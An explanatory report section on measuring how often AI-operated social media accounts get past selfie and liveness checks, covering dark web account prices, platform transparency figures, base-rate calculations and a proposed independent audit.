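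Dark web prices for identity packs and verified accounts come closest to showing how much a face check adds to the cost of an account. The Independent reports that AMLTRIX, an anti-money-laundering group, surveyed 25 dark web markets in early December 2025. Biometric Update's *Dark web identity trading in cheap ‘full identity packs’ undermine biometric security* reports that verified cryptocurrency accounts cost almost ten times as much as the identity data alone. AMLTRIX interprets the difference, about $270, as the price criminals pay someone else to get past live verification.

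That is probably too much to attribute to the check, because a verified cryptocurrency account can move money and a seller who risks prosecution wants a profit. Still, the prices suggest a limit on how well the checks work. A seller who pays $30 for a pack and gets $300 for a verified account must get at least one pack in ten through the check to break even. This assumes both asking prices are close to what people pay.

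LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2026), which sells fraud controls, says that criminals on dark web forums name real-time liveness checks among the measures that hinder them most. That is consistent with the markup, but it does not show how much a selfie check adds to the cost of a social media account. Facebook's badge is only a few months old, and there is no published market price for an account with one.

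### Which abuses a price would deter

A given price will stop only operators who make less than that from each account. Fake engagement is the easiest to price out. The index's *Methodology* cites research from 2022 and 2023 in which €10 bought 10,000 likes or 200 comments. At one dollar to the euro, a like brings in a tenth of a cent and a comment five cents. To cover an extra $2 a month, an account has to sell 2,000 likes, or about 67 a day. At $10 a month it has to sell 333 a day, which a platform should easily notice. Comments are harder to deter because an account can cover $10 a month by selling fewer than seven a day.

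Platforms quickly remove accounts that send out links in bulk, so spammers would need a new pass for each replacement account. If an account lasts a week and a pass costs $10, keeping one account running costs more than $40 a month. A face check could make that kind of spam unprofitable even if every attempt passed.

Romance scammers can afford a much higher price. Beluri and colleagues cite $2.7 billion in losses that Americans reported from scams starting on social media between January 2021 and June 2023. That total covers every kind of scam and gives no value per account, so suppose that a victim loses $5,000 and the AI costs $5 a month per account. With a single $10 check, an account costs $35 over five months, and the operator breaks even with one victim for every 143 accounts. Monthly checks raise the cost to $75, so the operator needs one victim for every 67 accounts. That would stop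 the least successful scammers, but scam compounds already pay $70 to $100 for an identity, so a $10 selfie check is unlikely to deter them.

Influence operations don't need to earn anything from their accounts, and a few well-placed accounts can be enough. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality fact-checking notes on X past the algorithm's threshold for display. X has since added defences, and the study tested only the core of X's rating system. But at $2 a month each, ten accounts add $20 a month to an operation's costs, which would deter almost nobody.

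The price per account matters more when an operator needs enough accounts to look like a crowd. To make up a share τ of a group with N honest members, the operator needs τN/(1 − τ) accounts. If 300 people post in the group for Ruth's town, an operator needs 100 accounts to be a quarter of the voices in the argument about the bypass. A single check adds $200 a month to the cost of running those accounts, and monthly checks with one account per person add $1,000. Either amount might deter a resident with a grudge, but a developer with a contract at stake might still pay it.

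Governments can afford far more. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where a visible phone number shows which country an account comes from. The University of Cambridge researchers think influence operations probably caused the rise by buying local numbers. If so, they kept buying as the price rose, but 15% of a $1 verification is only 15 cents, too little to show how much they would pay. To make up a quarter of a national debate that includes three million real people, an operation would need a million accounts, and monthly checks would add $10 million a month. If the checks also held each person to one account and the liveness test stopped synthetic faces, the operation would need a million people willing to show their faces every month, and recruiting them in secret would be harder than paying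 them.

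## How often AI-operated accounts get past the checks

Nobody outside Meta knows what share of the accounts with a Facebook Verified badge are AI-operated, and Meta may not know either. No platform has published what share of the accounts that passed its selfie check are AI-operated, or how often AI-operated accounts pass when they try. Platforms and security companies publish many other numbers about fakes, some in the billions, which are easy to mistake for these rates.

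### The missing number

For a platform with a badge, the share is

AI-operated accounts with the badge ÷ all accounts with the badge

Both counts have to come from the same day, because control of an account can change. The numerator includes "Daniel" if his synthetic face passed the liveness test. It also includes Ruth, who passed honestly and then connected an AI agent to her account, and any stolen account that AI now runs.

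The evasion rate is a different number: of the AI-operated accounts that attempt the check, the proportion that pass. If Ruth connects her agent six months after her selfie, she adds to the share without ever having evaded anything. The published figures measure neither of these:

| Figure | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempts | Tries that a platform or vendor stops | Often nothing |
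| Removed accounts | Fakes that a platform finds | Often nothing |
| Laboratory acceptance rate | Fakes that pass a test | Fakes that the laboratory presents |
| Fake-account prevalence | Estimated fakes in use | All active users |
| Evasion rate | AI-operated accounts that pass | AI-operated accounts that try |
| Share of badges | AI-operated accounts with a badge | All accounts with a badge |

A laboratory rate, such as the 2.8% from the Brno experiment, applies only to the tools tested and does not measure how many attackers there are.

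The result also depends on what a platform means by "verified." *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the European Commission fined X in December 2025, in part because users could buy a blue checkmark without meaningfully verifying their identity. A rate of AI-operated accounts based on X's blue checkmarks would therefore describe subscribers and show very little about how well a personhood check works.

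### Meta's estimates and removals

Meta publishes the closest thing to a prevalence figure. In a report under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing for investors, estimates that less than 5% of daily active people across Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp in the fourth quarter consisted solely of "violating" accounts, a category that includes bots and spam.

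The word "solely" means that Meta's estimate leaves out anyone it believes has an active account that breaks no rules, however many violating accounts they also have. An operator with one ordinary account and 500 bots would add nothing to the figure if Meta linked all 501 accounts to him, but the bots might count as 500 fake people if he hid the links well.

Reviewers make the estimate by checking a limited sample for accounts and behavior that appear inauthentic. They see less on WhatsApp because of encryption. A reviewer should recognize a crude spam account but may miss Ruth's, because its name, photos and years of history are real. Meta warns that the true number could differ significantly from its estimate. It also changed its method in the fourth quarter and believes this explains the rise from its previous figure, so the rise isn't evidence that bots became more common. Meta has a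 commercial reason to prefer a low number, since advertisers pay to reach people, but misleading investors would carry legal risks.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines fake accounts as those created to break the rules, along with personal profiles for a business or a pet. A woman who writes posts in her dog's name therefore has a fake account, even though no AI operates it.

The removal figures are much larger. Meta acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, or about 12 million a day. In a submission to a committee of British MPs, Meta (2026) gave a recent range of 687 million to 1.4 billion a quarter. These totals exclude the millions of attempts to create accounts that Meta blocks every day, but include accounts it catches within minutes. Each of those counts as much as an account that lasts for years,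 even if hardly anyone saw its posts.

Meta told the MPs that its automated systems found 99.9% of the accounts it acted on in the fourth quarter before any user reported them. That percentage excludes fake accounts that nobody found. If Meta's systems found 999 fakes, a user reported one more, and another 500 went unnoticed, the rate would still be 99.9%, although a third of the fakes would remain.

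Most of the billion accounts are probably crude. In the same submission, Meta described six covert influence networks that it disrupted in the first half of 2026. Together they had about 1,450 Facebook accounts, so few that missing them all would not have visibly changed Meta's quarterly total.

All the Meta prevalence figures date from 2025, before Facebook Verified existed. Fakes may be rarer among badge holders than among all users, because applicants need a clean record and a matching face. But scammers have more reason than most people to want a badge, so the share of fakes among badge holders could exceed 5%.

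### X and LinkedIn

In July 2026, X announced that it had removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). This is one of the few platform figures specifically about AI, but it counts only the accounts that X found, and it predates the liveness check that X introduced in October. It is also far smaller than the 800 million accounts that X told British MPs it had suspended in 2024 for manipulation and spam, as Engadget's *X says it suspended 800 million accounts in 2024* reports. AI-operated accounts might be a very small part of X's problem, or X might recognize only a very small part of them.

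X's removals would be hard to turn into a share because the account totals may themselves include fake, spam or bot accounts if they are active. This is according to the 2026 filing to go public by SpaceX, which now owns X, as quoted in *SpaceX's IPO Filing Shows Elon's Twitter 'Business Genius' Was a Fantasy*. X also permits some bots, and Hutchinson notes that it has launched chatbot accounts itself.

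X has not published how many accounts it has challenged with the liveness check, or how many passed. Even a pass rate would be ambiguous, because a rate of 80%, for example, could mean that X is challenging many genuine users, or that many people running AI-operated accounts are completing the check themselves with Touch ID on their phones.

LinkedIn's figures allow a rough estimate of how many fakes get past a check, though the check in question is its screening at sign-up. Fraud Blocker, a company that sells fraud protection, reproduces the numbers from LinkedIn's transparency reports:

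| Half-year | Stopped at registration | Restricted later by LinkedIn | Removed after reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2 2024 | 80.6 million | 19.7 million | 265,700 |
| H1 2025 | 61.2 million | 22.2 million | 385,900 |

In the first half of 2025, LinkedIn caught about 83.8 million fake accounts, of which 22.6 million (27%) had already got past registration. In the previous six months, the proportion was 20%. If most of the accounts caught after registration had signed up in the same period, the true proportion must be higher than 27%, because the fakes that LinkedIn never found also got past registration. This is a rate per attempt, and an operator who fails can try again.

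Fraud Blocker calls all these accounts bots, but it also describes another kind, in which scripts or browser extensions automate a real person's account. Ruth's agent would be of this kind, which the table doesn't cover.

LinkedIn's more recent numbers do seem to include some activity of that kind. In July, the company's chief product officer said it was blocking hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day and had prevented billions of other automation attempts in the previous couple of months (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). A single browser extension could make thousands of attempts, so the number of accounts involved can't be determined from these totals.

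Quiroz-Gutierrez also cites a study by Pangram, which makes software to detect AI-written text. The software flagged 40% of long LinkedIn posts and 30% of short ones as fully AI-generated. Pangram benefits if people believe AI text is everywhere. Even if its detector were perfect, the figures would count posts written by AI rather than accounts operated by AI. Some of those posts come from people who run their own accounts, and a small number of very active accounts could produce a large share of the posts.

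### What EU reports add

LinkedIn's Digital Services Act report for the first half of 2026 shows 56.5 million active users in the EU and 46% more detected inauthentic activity than in the previous half-year, according to Social Media Today. Some of the increase may come from improvements LinkedIn was making to its bot detection in 2026. If the share of inauthentic activity it caught had risen from 50% to 73%, detections would have risen by 46% with no change in the activity itself.

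*Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026), a Danish brief by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati on the transparency reports of the eight largest social media platforms, concludes that the reports give only limited insight into how the companies moderate content. Even if every platform reported enforcement counts in the same way, the counts would not reveal the share of badge holders that are AI-operated, because they leave out the accounts that matter most, those on which the platform took no action.

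### Deepfakes that vendors flag

Companies that sell face checks often publicize how many deepfake attempts they have seen and how fast the number is growing. A steep rise helps them sell more checks. A vendor can normally count only the deepfakes its software flagged, because those that passed look like real users.

An invented vendor shows how misleading such a count can be. In 2025 it runs ten million checks and flags 10,000 deepfakes. In 2026 it runs 20 million and flags 30,000, and it announces that attacks have tripled. Suppose, however, that its detector caught 40% of deepfakes in the first year and 80% in the second:

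| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 10 million | 20 million |
| Deepfakes flagged | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Deepfakes attempted | 25,000 | 37,500 |
| Deepfakes that passed | 15,000 | 7,500 |
| Attempts as a share of checks | 0.25% | 0.19% |

Attacks made up a smaller share of checks, and half as many got through, but the vendor could still accurately announce a threefold rise.

Many of these vendors' customers are banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, where a successful fake can be worth much more than a Facebook badge. An attack rate at a bank is therefore a poor guide to the rate on a social platform, even if the vendor publishes the number of checks.

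### Tinder's Face Check

Tinder's Face Check is a selfie check meant to confirm that users are real and match their profile photos. In October 2025, Tinder's owner, Match Group, reported in *First-of-Its-Kind Face Check Technology Helps Confirm Users Are Real* that after Tinder introduced the check, users' exposure to "potential bad actors" fell by more than 60% and reports of bad actors fell by more than 40%.

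These outcomes matter to users, so they are more useful than a count of removals. But Match Group attributes them to Face Check "coupled with other recent safety initiatives", so the check's own contribution is unknown. The company could have isolated it by introducing Face Check in randomly chosen regions and making the other changes everywhere.

The 60% also measures exposure. Suppose 100 bad accounts are active, and the ten busiest make up 60% of the times users see one. Removing those ten would cut exposure by 60% but leave 90 bad accounts in place. The fall in reports may have another explanation. Match Group says users' sense of authenticity and trust improved, and people who trust the profiles they see may report fewer of them, whether or not that trust is justified.

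The figures don't separate AI-operated accounts from those run by people. A married man who claims to be single might be counted as a bad actor, but a user whose chatbot writes all his messages might not. The remaining 40% of exposure isn't an evasion rate either, because some of it may have come from accounts that had not yet faced the check. The results suggest that a package of measures including a selfie check can make a dating app noticeably safer, but they don't show how many AI-operated accounts passed.

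### Tests that place bots on platforms

Outside researchers who try to get their own bots onto a platform know how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. In 2024, a team at the University of Notre Dame tried this on eight platforms and published a harmless test post from an AI bot on all of them, though Meta's platforms took several attempts. The team made too few attempts on each platform to estimate how often bots get in, and the test predates the selfie checks that Facebook and X introduced in 2026.

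The Zurich team's 13 AI accounts passed as human on Reddit for four months, but they faced no selfie check. The Cambridge researchers who track the price of fake accounts measured how often they could get Facebook accounts verified by phone number. Nobody has published a similar measurement for Facebook's badge or X's liveness check.

Without the platform's consent, researchers running such a test would have to break its terms, and they could deceive users who never agreed to take part, as the Zurich team did.

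### Why successful evasion goes uncounted

Unlike failed attempts to get past a check, which are recorded immediately, successful ones enter the data only if somebody discovers them later. World's several hundred cases of transferred IDs, for example, are only the ones that World found. Idena is a rare exception because outsiders could use its public ledger to estimate that operators controlled about 40% of all verified accounts, including those whose participants never complained. No social platform has such a public record.

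A platform can count only the evasions it detects, so one that never looks for them will record none. Suppose 1,000 AI-operated accounts earn a badge and the platform later finds 100 of them. If it then improves its detection and finds 300 of the next 1,000, the recorded number triples even though the same number got through.

The accounts that platforms find are also unlikely to be typical, since the busiest agents are the easiest to notice. Anyone who studies only these accounts will conclude that AI-operated accounts are busy and clumsy, and may build a detector that looks for those traits.

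Reports from victims don't fill the gap. A woman who loses her savings to a romance scam will probably report the account, but someone who spent an evening arguing with Ruth's agent about a bypass has no reason to suspect the account.

### What different evasion rates would mean

A hypothetical example shows how the evasion rate affects the share of badges that go to AI-operated accounts. One million accounts apply for a badge. AI operates 5% of them, or 50,000, and people run the other 950,000. The check passes 95% of the human-run accounts, so 902,500 of them get badges.

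If 10% of the AI-operated accounts pass, 5,000 of them get a badge, and they make up 5,000 ÷ 907,500, or about 0.6%, of all badge holders. If 60% pass, 30,000 get a badge and make up about 3.2%. In general,

share of badges = aq ÷ (aq + (1 − a)h)

where a is the proportion of applicants that are AI-operated, q is the evasion rate and h is the proportion of human applicants who pass. With h at 95%, the results for other values are:

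| AI-operated applicants | 10% of them pass | 60% pass | All pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 20.8% |

A share of 0.6% appears twice, once for a fairly strict check that many AI-operated accounts attempt and once for a weak check that few attempt. A platform could therefore have few AI-operated badge holders only because operators don't yet want the badge. If the badge became valuable, the share could rise quickly without any change in the software.

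In the last column, AI-operated accounts make up a slightly larger share of badge holders than of applicants, because the check turns away some people but no AI-operated accounts.

The evasion rate also averages over kinds of account that pass at different rates. Suppose 40,000 of the 50,000 AI-operated accounts use synthetic faces and 5% of them pass, while the other 10,000 belong to real people like Ruth and 95% of them pass. Then 2,000 synthetic-face accounts and 9,500 accounts with real owners get a badge, and together they make up about 1.3% of badged accounts. A perfect liveness test would stop all 2,000 but lower that share only to about 1.0%.

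A small share of accounts can produce a much larger share of what users read. If the 5,000 AI-operated accounts in the first calculation each write 20 times as many posts as the average human badge holder, they write about 10% of the posts from badge holders. It would help if platforms that publish the share of accounts that are AI-operated also published those accounts' share of posts or views.

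### A study that would answer the question

A useful study would need to measure how many AI-operated accounts pass the checks, how many badge holders are AI-operated, and how both numbers change over time. Meta, X or any other platform with a proof-of-personhood check could commission it, but an independent group should run it and publish the results whatever they are.

Researchers would measure the evasion rate using test accounts that the platform has authorised but its moderators don't know about. Some accounts would use synthetic faces, and others would belong to volunteers who record a genuine selfie and then let an AI agent take over. The researchers would report the two groups separately. If 20 of 200 accounts with synthetic faces passed, the evasion rate for that group would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 15%. This rate would apply only to the methods the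 researchers tried, and a skilled attacker might get past the checks more often.

To avoid repeating the Zurich team's mistake, the accounts could post only in groups whose members had agreed to take part. This would protect other users but make the test less realistic, because the platform may be less likely to notice an account that never approaches strangers.

Researchers could use the same accounts to estimate how many AI-operated accounts the platform misses after giving them badges. Suppose 100 of the researchers' accounts get a badge and the platform discovers 30 within six months. If real operators' accounts are equally easy to find, and the platform removes 3,000 of those with badges in the same period, there were probably about 10,000 in total. Experienced operators are likely to be better at hiding than researchers, and if so, the true number is higher.

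An audit of randomly selected badge holders would estimate the share of badges held by AI-operated accounts. Auditing only suspicious accounts would repeat the bias in the existing data. Platforms already know how to sample. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), for instance, puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at between 0.07% and 0.08% in the second quarter. But measured prevalence also depends on the people who label the sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in the same category on Instagram to changes in how the company trained its reviewers and organized their work. An audit would have to use the same criteria every time.

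If an audit of n randomly chosen accounts finds no AI-operated ones, the true share could still be above zero. When the share is p, the chance of missing every one is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of about

3 ÷ n

So finding no AI-operated accounts in a sample of 300 rules out shares above about 1%, and finding none in 3,000 rules out shares above about 0.1%. An audit of 3,000 accounts could also easily distinguish the two results in the base-rate example, since it would find about 17 AI-operated accounts at the lower share and about 97 at the higher one.

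The rule assumes that auditors recognize every AI-operated account they examine. If they recognize only a proportion s, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (ns). With 3,000 accounts and auditors who catch half, the bound doubles to 0.2%. If auditors also wrongly classify 1% of human accounts as AI-operated, an audit of 3,000 accounts will produce about 30 false cases, more than the 17 real ones at the lower share. The researchers would need to confirm each case, and the platform shouldn't suspend anyone based on the audit alone.

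Refusals could also make the result inconclusive. If 300 of the 3,000 badge holders don't respond and the other 2,700 accounts are found to be human-operated, the non-respondents might be busy people or might all be AI-operated, so the AI-operated share of the sample could be as high as 10%. Researchers would have to investigate the non-respondents in some other way.

Asking badge holders for another selfie would be a cheap audit, but it would miss almost all puppeteering. It might expose Daniel if the liveness test had improved since he passed, but Ruth would pass again, and so would the owner of a rented profile. For such accounts s is close to zero, so the bound is useless. Even if all 3,000 people sampled passed, agents could be running 5% of the accounts or 50%.

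An audit of control needs evidence of how the posts were produced. With the owner's consent, researchers could check which programs have access to the account and read the drafts in an agent's app, including any the owner rejected. They could also interview the owner live about what the account posted that week. Someone who let an agent write 400 replies may not know what is in most of them. People forget their own posts too, so the researchers should first test the interview on volunteers who write all their own posts and on others whose agents write them. That would let them estimate s and the false cases to expect.

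The audit would then have to follow the same badge holders for months. Suppose every badge holder is human on the first day, and each month one in 200 of those still running their own accounts hands the account to an agent or loses it to someone who uses one. If nobody takes an account back, AI will operate about 5.8% of the accounts after a year, even though no AI-operated account got past the check. The researchers should visit without warning, because an owner who knows the date can disconnect the agent a week earlier and write her own posts until the visit.
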